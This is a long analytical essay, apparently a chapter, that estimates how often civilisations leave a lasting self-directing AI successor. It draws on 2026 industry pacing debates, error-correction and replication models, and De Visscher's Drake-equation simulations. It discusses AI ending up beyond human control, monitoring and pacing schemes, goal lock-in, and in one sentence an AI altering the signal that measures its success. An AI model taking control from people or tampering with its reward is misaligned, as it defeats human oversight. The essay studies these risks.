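In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that safety and security concerns would delay the next model until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better protection for the model and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and its makers' intentions.

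Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement and a slower pace overall. He says the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. He also welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report incidents.

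On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Business Standard, the proposal would require developers to put safeguards in place before their systems crossed each successive threshold. OpenAI also wants common standards, because it says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies have slowed down somewhat and asked for rules that would make their rivals do the same.

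The delays are short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks it must stop, and calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. At 14 days each, the six generations of models he assumes before AI reaches a critical level would add only 84 days. The six-week delay is also partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing research on a smaller scale, although the company says it will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

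Outsiders cannot easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It says a delay probably did occur, because the company had disclosed it in October in its share sale documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But rivals deciding whether to slow down would want better evidence.

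Meanwhile, investment and competition continue. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most ever raised in a listing. The company had released new models ten days earlier. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

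Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a lead of this size gives enough time. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an agreement with China. It favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating. This plan is much more cautious, but its restraint still depends on a rival, because if China refused, the Project would want development to resume, though only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race.

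thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds a similar problem in Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front in order to set an example of safety. Competitors may copy the safety practices, but they also have to copy the speed. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and argues that the influence is worth it.

None of these delays rules out building a self-sustaining AI later. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and Amodei's proposals concern how to build it and how fast. Because b has no deadline, a delay of six weeks or sixty years doesn't change it if people then build the same machine and lose control of it in the same way. A delay lowers b if people use the time to learn how to keep AI under control, or to reach an agreement that lasts. Earth in 2026 is fairly good evidence that a competitive species keeps building more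 capable AI despite serious worries about it. The evidence on whether such a species keeps control is much weaker, because no AI can yet manage without people.

Only a few people make these decisions. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such AI at all, and predicts that voters would refuse. If that is right, humans might show much more restraint under different institutions, and the same species could have a high or low b depending on who decides.

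### Alternatives that might last

A civilisation could keep its machines as tools permanently. OpenAI's proposal would allow machines to surpass people within limits, so it is less restrictive than MacGowan and Ordway's remedy of keeping machines unintelligent. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. thezvi says the scheme would also need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set one. thezvi concludes that every proposed alternative to handing over control is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

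That judgement may reflect the state of human knowledge in 2026 more than a permanent obstacle. A civilisation with centuries to study its machines might learn to make reliable tools, or settle for narrow ones that cannot run an industry together. But it would have to pass this discipline on to every later generation. It would also have to survive, because if it died out, tools able to run an industry without it would become its successors even if they never rebelled.

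Humans could coexist with machines for a long time and still be succeeded by them. Elon Musk, whom thezvi quotes, expects people living alongside a superintelligence to become "like pet Labradors". However well the machines treat their makers, coexistence counts against b only if the biological species can still overrule the machines or the machines still depend on it. Two societies that needed each other could last a long time without either succeeding the other, but only while the machines were unable or unwilling to take over what their partners did.

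A species could instead improve its own biology. This would satisfy the Intelligence Principle without an AI successor, particularly if people with better brains also had better tools. Improving human biology would also raise OpenAI's proposed limit, which is defined relative to people's capabilities. Dick thinks the structure of the human brain limits what genetic engineering can achieve, but this applies to other species only if their brains have similar constraints. Even a species less intelligent than its machines might remain in charge, since people already control many systems that calculate far better than they do.

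The remaining alternative is a lasting prohibition. Suppose a ban on self-directing AI has a constant chance μ of failing each year, and the civilisation has a constant chance λ of ending while the ban is in force. If failure of the ban soon leads to a successor, the chance that this happens before the civilisation ends is

b = μ / (μ + λ)

A ban that lasts 1,000 years on average has a μ of 0.1 per cent. If the civilisation's annual risk of ending is 0.01 per cent, b is 91 per cent. If that risk is 1 per cent, b is 9 per cent, because most such civilisations end before the ban fails. A civilisation with a low risk of ending therefore needs a much more durable ban than one with a high risk to keep b equally low. At the lower of the natural extinction rates that Bailey cites, one in 87,000 a year, a ban would have to last 87,000 years on average to reduce b to 50 per cent.

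The risk that a ban fails could change over time. Habit, religion or efficient policing might strengthen a ban as it ages, and a species that never wanted artificial minds might not need one. Cheaper computers would tend to weaken a ban, as would forgetting the reasons for it. The nuclear and biological weapons treaties have lasted for a little over half a century, and people who remember why their governments signed them are still alive.

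## Whether an artificial successor would last

The last factor, l, is the probability that an AI successor lasts a million years. If it faces the same risk h of ending every year, the survival formula for s applies here too:

l = exp(−1,000,000 × h)

Over a million years, an annual risk of one in ten million gives an l of 90 per cent, and one in a million gives 37 per cent. At one in 100,000, fewer than one successor in 20,000 would last the full period. Bailey's lower limit for natural human extinction, one in 87,000 a year, would leave about one species in 100,000 alive after a million years. A successor would need an annual risk about 17 times lower than that limit to have an even chance of lasting as long.

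### What has to last

The machines would wear out soonest. Curtis and colleagues consider the extreme case of computers that orbit the huge black hole at the centre of a galaxy and run on radiation from the gas falling into it. Wind and ultraviolet light could completely strip away their panels in less than a million years, and protective shields would need constant renewal. If the computers stopped adjusting their orbits, the swarm could become unstable within a few orbital periods. Hardware in a quieter place would last longer, but a successor would still have to replace it. If it replaced its machines every 50 years, it would go through 20,000 generations of them in a million years.

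An artificial successor's industry therefore has to last as well, or at least be recoverable. In their newsletter *Future Matters*, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise a proposal by Avi Loeb and two colleagues for a data store on the Moon that would hold a continuously updated record of books, articles and genetic information. The plan relies on lunar settlers to act on the record after a catastrophe on Earth, and an artificial successor would likewise need some working machines to use its archives.

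A lineage of AIs can outlast any particular mind in it, and can continue even if every mind, machine and goal in it changes. Because the definition of a successor includes a society of AIs, l requires only an unbroken line of artificial minds that direct their own affairs, with an industry to support them. A change of goals lowers l only if the new goals lead the successor to neglect its upkeep or destroy itself.

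### Making every part

In engineering, closure is the share of its own parts that an industrial system can make. Engineers sometimes call the parts it must import "vitamins". NASA's 1982 study of advanced automation for space missions examined a lunar factory that would build copies of itself, but nobody has yet built one.

A system with high closure, meaning that it can make most of its own parts, can still be far from independent. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make everything in it except 4 tonnes of chips and precision parts, which are also the hardest parts to make. Its closure is 96 per cent by weight. If it replaces all its equipment every 50 years, it will need 80,000 tonnes of imported parts over a million years, 800 times its own weight. Without those imports it would stop within decades, or somewhat later if it had a large store of spares.

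Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether anyone has worked out a full process for turning asteroid material into finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth. A block diagram with a box marked "smelter" would not be enough, because each process uses up linings, chemicals and tools that another process must supply. The metallurgist also asks how a probe could insulate its wires and package its chips using only inorganic materials. On Earth, manufacturers mostly use plastics made from oil and gas for both. If the probe could not bring the parts that are hardest to make from Earth, its starting equipment might be too heavy for any rocket to launch. The metallurgist suspects that these limits, along with the ageing of materials over voyages of 10,000 years or more, make replication much harder than the laws of physics alone would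 suggest.

These doubts apply less to a successor that stays at home. It would inherit its makers' mines, refineries and chip factories, and would never have to fit them into a spacecraft. It could use plastics, and replace ageing parts before they failed. The industry would already have closure, except for the work people do in it. If the successor took over all that work, it would only have to keep the system running as ores ran out and conditions changed.

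AI on Earth is still far from that position, as plans to move it into space show. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, SpaceX presented a design in June 2026 for a satellite data centre with an average computing load of about 120 kilowatts and solar panels about 70 metres across. The satellite would not need a power station, but people would still make its chips, launch it and replace it when it failed. SpaceX and its partners have announced a chip factory in Austin, Texas, and hope eventually to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon, though these are much easier to make than chips. The paper treats these targets as commercial ambitions that engineers have yet to validate.

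The same paper argues that expansion through space does not require perfect self-replication. Machines could repair each other, salvage parts, carry modular spares and receive new equipment from older, better developed sites. Each outpost could then be much simpler, but at least one site, or the network as a whole, would still need closure, meaning the ability to make every part. Outposts that depended on one chip factory would all start to fail within decades of losing it.

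### Ten sites and a shared risk

Suppose a successor has ten sites that can each run without the others. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in any century, and the surviving sites rebuild the lost ones at the end of the century. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The successor would then last a trillion years on average, about 70 times the present age of the universe.

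Most of this comes from rebuilding. If nobody replaced lost sites, the last of the ten would disappear after about 2,800 years on average. Starting with a thousand sites would extend that only to a little over 7,000 years, because most of the extra sites would be lost in the first few thousand years. A large stock of copies therefore helps much less than an industry that can make new ones.

If there is also a risk of one in 10,000 per century that something destroys all the sites together, the expected lifetime falls from a trillion years to about a million, and l is 37 per cent. This shared risk is a million times greater than the chance of ten separate losses, so adding more sites would make no noticeable difference. To raise l to 90 per cent, the successor would have to reduce the shared risk to about one in 95,000 per century.

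Spreading sites across star systems removes some shared risks. A single impact could destroy every site on a planet, and the death of a star would threaten every site around it. But sites in different systems could still share a software fault or design weakness. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a scenario with millions or even billions of sites within a few million years, any of which could be shut down by the civilisation that launched them. This would protect against runaway copying, but a mistaken or stolen command could also shut down every site at once.

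Distance would tend to create differences between sites, and these differences would reduce such faults. Curtis and colleagues point out that signals would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm of computers around a star like the Sun, and days to years to cross one around a very large black hole. They think this delay may matter more than the energy supply in determining whether the machines form one intelligence or a loose federation. Two sites five light years apart would wait ten years for each reply. They would probably come to think separately, which would protect the lineage from one mind's mistakes but might also produce rivals.

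### Copying a goal exactly

In *Artificial general intelligence and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could for the first time make it possible for institutions to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions or even trillions of years. In van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary, a significant fraction of the world's powers would first have to agree to set up such institutions and enable them to defend themselves. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and the next generation understands the rules differently. An AI could keep a detailed digital record of complicated values, correct errors in it, and store copies far enough apart that some would survive a local disaster.

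Error correction can preserve a record of a successor's goals very reliably if there are enough copies. Suppose the record takes up a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If the successor keeps three copies and restores each bit to the majority value every year, a bit goes wrong permanently only if at least two of its copies flip in the same year. Over a million years, that would still happen about three million times. With eleven copies, at least six would have to flip in the same year, and the chance of even one wrong bit in the whole million years would be less than one in 10^15, provided the copies fail independently.

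Random errors therefore need not limit how long a digital record lasts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt a well-designed institution of this kind. Either could affect all the copies at once, like the risk that limited the ten sites to a million years, and error correction does not reduce such risks. They argue that such an institution is possible if enough powerful actors want one, which does not show how often civilisations would create one or how often AI successors would adopt the same methods.

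An AI could preserve its goals most simply if they sat in a separate file that the rest of its mind consulted. Engineers do not build today's leading AI systems that way. Whatever goals these systems have depend on billions of numbers that also encode their knowledge and skills, so further training can change the goals too. A successor could copy all the numbers exactly and never train the system again, but it would then be limited to what that system already knew. It could instead store an unchanged early mind and consult it about proposed changes, but after a hundred thousand years of new science, the early mind might not understand the proposals.

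Participants in an online discussion, *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, disagree over how well error correction could protect an AI from corruption. One suggests that a well-designed AI could give later versions enough error-correcting codes to avoid corruption until the heat death of the universe. Another replies that such codes do not protect a system at every level at which it operates. A code can confirm that two files match, but not that a sensor is measuring correctly, that a robot has done what its instructions required, or that a plan still serves its goal in a changed world. A successor could check these things in other ways, but the checks would need judgement, and there is no simple formula for how often judgement fails.

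Preventing every change of values might also require banning any reasoning that could lead to one, including much of philosophy. New technology often raises philosophical questions, such as whether a modified copy of a mind is still the same mind. A successor that refused to consider them might be slower to deal with new dangers, so very stable goals could shorten its life. If the makers used the same methods to preserve a ban on self-directing AI, that would lower b.

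### Copying machines less exactly

Physical parts are harder to copy accurately than files. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, Kowald (2015) argues that copying errors could stop von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would build copies of themselves from local material and send them on to other stars.

Kowald begins with living cells. Structures called ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes, so faulty ribosomes can build worse ones. Biologists who modelled this process in the 1970s found that if ribosomes are less accurate than a critical threshold, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. This is called an error catastrophe. If ribosomes are more accurate than the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells.

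A probe's tools also cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so its copies could deteriorate even if its software never changed. In Kowald's toy model, the quality of a probe after n generations, S, and the time it takes to build the next one, T, are

S = q^n and T = k / (S − S_d)

He sets q at 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its quality, and S_d, the level at which replication fails, at 0.1. With k at 425, the first copy takes 500 years. Replication fails after 45 generations, so if stars are five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years from home. If they travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, they take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and 114,000 to cover the next 100.

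The same decline could affect a successor that never left its planet. If it rebuilt its machines every 50 years and lost 5 per cent of their quality each time, it would reach Kowald's point of failure in about 2,250 years. To stay above that point for a million years, it could lose no more than about 0.012 per cent per generation.

Kowald accepts that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, just as cells do, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows replication. Biological makers who live for a few thousand years at most would care more about quick results from nearby stars than about what happened to the hundredth generation of probes. This argument plausibly explains why a species might build imperfect probes, but it is a weak reason to expect an AI successor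 to neglect its own machinery, because a successor that planned to last would itself benefit from the extra accuracy.

A tool can also be at least as accurate as the tools that made it. Since the nineteenth century, engineers have made very flat metal plates without a flat original by comparing three plates in pairs and scraping away the high spots. They can also measure parts against wavelengths of light, which do not wear out. In Kowald's model, any q below 1 eventually leads to collapse, but practices like these could hold quality steady for as long as the successor kept them up, though they would take time and energy.

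### Rivals, variants and bad goals

Copies that work well may still turn against each other. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* discusses this idea in connection with Duncan Forgan's work. A probe contains refined metal and working chips, so another probe could avoid a great deal of mining by taking it apart. This would reduce the number of probes but need not end the lineage. Animals have hunted each other for more than 500 million years, and both predators and prey are still plentiful. A war that could destroy every site at once would be a much greater threat to the lineage.

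Variation could change a successor's goals even without a war. Suppose one site in a million starts to make 1 per cent more copies of itself in each generation than the others. Its descendants would be as numerous as all the rest after about 1,400 generations, or 70,000 years if each generation takes 50 years. Over a million years, the goals of a variant with even a very small copying advantage could therefore replace the original ones almost everywhere. Error correction would prevent accidental variants but not deliberate ones, though policing might stop those too. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that a strategic AI would treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk, and so keep its own replication slow and open to inspection.

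Selection of this kind is more likely to eliminate the successor's goals than to end its lineage, because sites that maintain and copy themselves replace those that neglect their upkeep. A successor whose sites all have the same goals lacks this protection. If those goals turn out to be incompatible with survival, every site will fail.

An artificial successor's goals could lead to its own end, even if they were not hostile to anyone. An AI built to complete a project might have no reason to maintain itself afterwards. One built to serve its makers might shut down when the last of them died. Another might learn to alter the signal that measures its success, and then neglect everything except keeping that signal high. A successor could also fail because it did not plan far enough ahead. Van der Merwe and Stafforini report that Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman favour developing AI systems with short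 time horizons, because they think such systems would help people keep control of AI with long-term goals. A successor descended from short-horizon systems might run its factories competently but never prepare for a shortage two centuries away.

How often such failures would occur depends on how the AI became independent. It could hardly have taken over an entire industry without being able to plan and make repairs, so the least competent systems would never have become independent. But an AI could manage for its first century with goals that would no longer make sense after ten thousand.

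### After the machines

A successor might also last without remaining a society of machines. In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, Ćirković (2018) questions the common assumption that postbiological existence is a final stage. He argues that in a broad range of scenarios the trend would reverse, and postbiological intelligence would rejoin the living universe, in a wide sense of "living", until nobody could tell the products of its culture from the natural environment. He presents this as speculation, and says it has practical consequences for SETI.

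An artificial successor that needed durable hardware might well design something similar to a bacterium. A bacterium makes all its own working parts from simple chemicals, repairs itself and needs no chip factory. Designers of self-replicating machines have difficulty getting a machine to make all its own parts, which is known as the closure problem.

Whether this would count towards l depends on what remained in charge. Minds that ran on engineered tissue could continue the succession, but a forest descended from engineered seeds could not, because nothing in it would direct its affairs. Many generations of unguided reproduction would blur the distinction. The most practical rule is to count the successor as lasting for as long as minds descended from designed ones direct its affairs, whatever those minds are made of.

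Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, lists what an intellect would need before it could do without technology altogether: immortality, perfect memory, unlimited capacity to process information and complete communion with other minds. Any physical mind short of that ideal would still need energy and repair. If it had built its own body to provide both, it could meet those needs without any industry that an astronomer would recognise.

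### Estimating a lifetime from an age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last from its age alone. If we observe it at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 per cent of its life. At the start of that range, 2.5 per cent of its life is over and 97.5 per cent remains, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. Humans have used radio for about 126 years, so on this reasoning its use will last between 3 and 4,900 more years, with 95 per cent confidence. By the same reasoning, the chance that something of age t lasts at least another Y years is t / (t + Y), which gives radio use about a one in 8,000 chance of lasting another million years.

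The method assumes that we know nothing else relevant and that the moment of observation is not special. For a one-day-old baby, it gives a 97.5 per cent chance of death within 39 days. We reject that estimate because we know how long other babies have lived. We have no such knowledge about AI successors to correct the estimate, and no age to put into the formula.

Under Lindy's law, the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply this to signs of alien technology that need energy and maintenance, such as radio transmissions. They exclude relics and pollution, which can persist without maintenance. They argue that long-lived transmissions should be rare because they use more energy and require their makers to solve harder problems, but that makers who have solved those problems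 can probably keep transmitting for a long time.

They represent this with a power law in which the probability of a lifetime L, between one year and a billion years, is proportional to L^(−α). A larger α makes long lifetimes rarer. If the average remaining life is a times the present age, α = 2 + 1/a, so α must be greater than 2. If the median remaining life is proportional to the present age instead, α can be any number greater than 1. Gott's formula corresponds to an α of 2.

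The table applies the same power law to AI successors. It includes an α of 1, which represents complete ignorance of even the order of magnitude.

| α | Share lasting a million years, if all last at least 1 year | If all last at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | One in a million | One in 10,000 |
| 3 | One in a trillion | One in 100 million |

Under the power law, the annual risk falls with age instead of staying constant. With an α of 2, a successor that has lasted 100 years has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in the next year, and one that has lasted 10,000 years has about a 0.01 per cent chance. A falling risk is reasonable if fragile successors fail early and the others learn from experience. But l could be anywhere from 43 per cent to one in a trillion, depending on the choice of α and the minimum lifetime, and there are no data on successors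 to guide either choice.

Finding one ancient alien machine would not show that such machines usually last, because it could be a very unusual survivor. Balbi and Grimaldi show that if transmissions have begun at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to how long it lasts. With an α of 1.5, their formulas imply that 95 per cent of transmissions end within about 400 years, but that half of those astronomers detected would last more than 250 million years.

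Balbi and Grimaldi acknowledge that they assume alien technologies develop along similar lines to those on Earth. It is not even clear what on Earth an artificial successor should be compared to. If the successor is a continuation of AI research, which is about 70 years old, Gott's method gives it between 2 and 2,700 more years. If it is the latest form of life on Earth, which is about 4 billion years old, the method gives it at least 100 million more years.

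## Estimates of how common artificial successors are

Nobody has measured any of the four factors in the succession probability, so the values below are only illustrations. Multiplying them can show how far two people might reasonably disagree about how often civilisations produce a durable AI successor, and which factors cause most of the disagreement, but it can't show the actual frequency.

| Factor | Pessimist | Optimist | Ratio | Optimist's q after adopting the pessimist's value for this factor alone |
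|---|---|---|---|---|
| d: continued work would reach a self-sustaining AI | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 21% |
| s: the civilisation survives that long | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 6% |
| b: it builds the AI, which comes to direct itself | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 12% |
| l: the AI lasts a million years | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 7% |
| q: all four | 0.0006 | 0.55 | 912 | |

The pessimist believes that about one civilisation in 1,700 leaves a durable successor, and the optimist believes that more than half do. Most of the difference comes from their estimates of survival and durability, which together account for a factor of 76, while the other two estimates account for a factor of 12.

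These two factors vary so much because small annual risks compound over long periods. If a civilisation has a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each year, the optimist's value for s implies that AI takes about 50 years to arrive, and the pessimist's implies 2,300 years. The optimist's value for l implies an annual risk of about one in 4.5 million, and the pessimist's implies one in 430,000. Nobody can yet tell which of those is closer to the truth.

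The pessimist could also choose a much lower value for l. Under Gott's formula, a successor that has already lasted 100 years has only a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years. With that value, q falls to about one in 1.7 million, and the difference in l alone accounts for a factor of 8,000 between the two readers' estimates.

A reader who thinks the table's pessimist and optimist are equally likely to be right should expect about 27 per cent of civilisations to leave a successor. This is about half the optimist's figure, because the pessimist's adds almost nothing to the average. An undecided reader's estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely they think the optimist is to be right.

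### Counting civilisation-years

*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) uses an old forest to illustrate the effect of long lifetimes on a population. Trees more than 1,000 years old might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10 per cent of those standing on any given day.

Long-lived successors can predominate in the same way. In the earlier example, ten of a thousand civilisations (q = 0.01) leave successors that last a million years. If each biological phase lasts 300 years instead of the 1,000 assumed there, machines account for 97 per cent of civilisation-years instead of 91, although 99 per cent of civilisations leave no successor.

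This result assumes that the other 990 civilisations end after 300 years. If they also last a million years, they contribute 990 million civilisation-years, and the machine share falls to about 1 per cent. If only ten of the 990 last that long, biological civilisations and machines hold roughly equal shares.

It therefore matters why civilisations fail to produce successors. If they destroy themselves, they add few years to the biological total, and even the pessimist's q of 0.0006 gives machines two-thirds of civilisation-years. If they survive and keep their machines under control, they may last as long as any successor. If one civilisation in a hundred lasts a million years in biological form, the same q gives machines about 5.5 per cent. Machines probably predominate among existing civilisations if most species die young, but this is less certain if species tend to be wise and durable.

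The calculation also relies on two kinds of civilisation having very different lifetimes. Kipping and colleagues instead use a single exponential distribution of lifetimes, which results if civilisations face a constant risk of ending. Counting by civilisation-years then only doubles the average lifetime, whereas in the example with ten successors it raises the average from 10,300 years to about 970,000. They chose the exponential for its simplicity, and it fits the lifespans of fossil families and of past human civilisations, which lasted 336 years on average. Neither sample includes an artificial successor, so neither can show whether successors would form a separate, much longer-lived group.

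A count of civilisation-years must also exclude machines that have outlasted their makers. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) point out that how long a technological trace lasts can be almost entirely independent of the age of the civilisation that produced it. Their simulations suggest that astronomers are likely to detect only the longest-lasting traces. If astronomers found old machines, most of them could therefore be relics with no intelligence directing them.

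### De Visscher's simulation

The example above uses one value for each quantity. Alex De Visscher, a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, used ranges instead. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), he applied the Drake equation to biological civilisations and to AIs, and compared the results. He used a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random. Each simulation had at least 100,000 runs.

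He took most of his ranges from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used the same method on the Drake equation. Most of the distributions are log-uniform, so each order of magnitude is equally likely. A value between 1 and 10 per cent, for example, is as likely as one between 10 and 100 per cent.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
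| Habitable planets per star | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Fraction of those that develop life | Near 0 to 1 | 0.13 |
| Fraction of those that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 |
| Chance that an intelligent species can communicate between stars | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an intelligent species makes an AI that can do so | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Lifetime of biological civilisations, base case | 100 to 10 billion years | 1,000 years |
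| Lifetime of AIs, base case | 100 to 10 billion years | 1 million years |

The range for AI comes from De Visscher's assumption that developing an AI is an additional filter, just as hard to pass as the filter of developing interstellar communication. If a species has a 10 per cent chance of passing each, it has a 1 per cent chance of passing both.

He chose a short median lifetime for biological civilisations because they have many ways to destroy themselves. In one of two other scenarios, biological civilisations have the same distribution of lifetimes as AIs, with a median of a million years. In the other, the biological median stays at 1,000 years, while AIs have a median of 100 million years and an average of a billion.

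De Visscher then classifies the Milky Way in each run. He counts it as artificial if the calculated number of AIs is greater than one, however many biological civilisations it also contains. He counts it as biological if only the calculated number of biological civilisations is greater than one, and as empty otherwise.

| Scenario | Median number of biological civilisations | Median number of AIs | Artificial | Biological | Empty |
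|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.46 | 0.68 | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Equal lifetimes | 68 | 0.68 | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| Long-lived AI | 0.46 | 103 | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

For the whole universe, the artificial outcome occurs in 99.52 per cent of runs both in the base case and with equal lifetimes, and in 99.97 per cent with long-lived AI.

These percentages are shares of runs, not of civilisations. In the base case, 48 per cent of the combinations of inputs produced more than one AI in the Milky Way. The inputs are so uncertain that the number of biological civilisations ranges from three billionths to 37 million across the middle 98 per cent of runs.

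*SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of that year's research, summarises De Visscher as arguing that AIs should outnumber biological intelligences in the Galaxy. De Visscher's median numbers strongly support this only if AIs are long-lived. In the base case, the two are about equally common, and if both last equally long, biological civilisations are about 100 times more numerous.

### The chance of making an AI

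De Visscher puts the median chance that an intelligent species makes a communicating AI at only 1 per cent, so his result does not come from assuming that AI is easy to make. He gives the species a 10 per cent median chance of learning to communicate at all, so about one in ten technological civilisations goes on to make such an AI. The comparable figure in the chain, d × s × b, is 0.6 per cent for the pessimist and 68 per cent for the optimist.

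But no evidence supports the second filter. De Visscher assumes it is as hard to pass as the first because he has no better figure, and nothing about radio indicates how hard it is to make an AI. His definition also differs from that of a successor, because it includes an AI that can send signals between stars but still takes orders from its makers, and excludes one that directs its own affairs but never transmits.

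The results don't quite match the stated range, either. When lifetimes are equal, the two kinds of civilisation differ only in their chance of arising, which has a median of 10 per cent for biological civilisations and 1 per cent for artificial ones. Biological civilisations should therefore be about ten times as numerous, but in De Visscher's figures they are about 100 times as numerous at the 1st percentile, the median and the 99th. A range for AI of 0.0001 to 0.01, instead of 0.0001 to 1, would produce exactly this pattern. If the simulation used the narrower range, its results understate his case, because with the stated range about 59 per cent of base-case runs would count the Milky Way as artificial, up from 48.

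### How much the lifetimes matter

De Visscher tested his conclusion by changing several other inputs. In one test, he cut the number of habitable planets per star to between 0.0001 and 0.01 to allow for stellar winds that strip the atmospheres from many planets. The Milky Way was then artificial in about 25 per cent of runs, biological in 13 per cent and empty in 62 per cent. In another test, he made life far rarer, with a median chance of about four in a billion billion per habitable planet. The Milky Way was then artificial in 3.5 per cent of runs, biological in 1.5 per cent and empty in about 95 per cent.

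The artificial outcome remained the likelier of the two in both tests, but these tests could hardly have reversed the order. Stars, planets, life and intelligence affect both kinds of civilisation equally, so they cancel when one number is divided by the other:

number of AIs / number of biological civilisations = (chance of making an AI × AI lifetime) / (chance of communicating × biological lifetime)

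Only the four quantities on the right affect which kind is more numerous. With the stated medians for the two chances, AIs outnumber biological civilisations only if AIs last more than ten times as long. The base case assumes that the median lifetime of AIs is a thousand times as long, but no observations support this.

The lifetime in the Drake equation is an average across civilisations, so a few very old ones can raise it enormously. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Case for Technosignatures* that humanity may therefore be a poor guide to the average. The table shows how large the effect can be by applying the power law that Balbi and Grimaldi use to AIs that last between 100 years and 10 billion years, the limits in De Visscher's base case.

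| α | Average lifetime | Half of AIs end within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 million years | 1 million years |
| 1.5 | 1 million years | 400 years |
| 2 | 1,840 years | 200 years |

With an α of 1.5, only about 1 per cent of AIs last a million years, but those few raise the average lifetime to a million years. With an α of 2, the average AI lifetime is less than twice the median that De Visscher gives biological civilisations in his base case. After the extra filter, AIs would be only about a fifth as numerous as biological civilisations.

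De Visscher's ranges include pessimistic lifetimes. Garrett gives 100 to 200 years for a civilisation whose AI destroys it before it settles other planets. About a third of the biological lifetimes drawn in De Visscher's base case fall within that range, but only about 4 per cent of the AI lifetimes do. If AI usually destroys itself along with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war scenario, De Visscher's range for AI is far too optimistic.

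### Galaxies that contain both kinds

The rule for classifying galaxies matters most when lifetimes are equal. When the calculated number of AIs is two, a typical run might have 200 biological civilisations, and De Visscher would still classify that galaxy as artificial.

His inputs imply that the number of biological civilisations exceeds one in about 45 per cent of runs in the base case and with long-lived AI, and in about 70 per cent with equal lifetimes. Subtracting the runs he counts as biological leaves those in which both kinds are present. The approximate results are:

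| Scenario | Only artificial | Both | Only biological | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 18% | 30% | 16% | 36% |
| Equal lifetimes | 7% | 41% | 29% | 23% |
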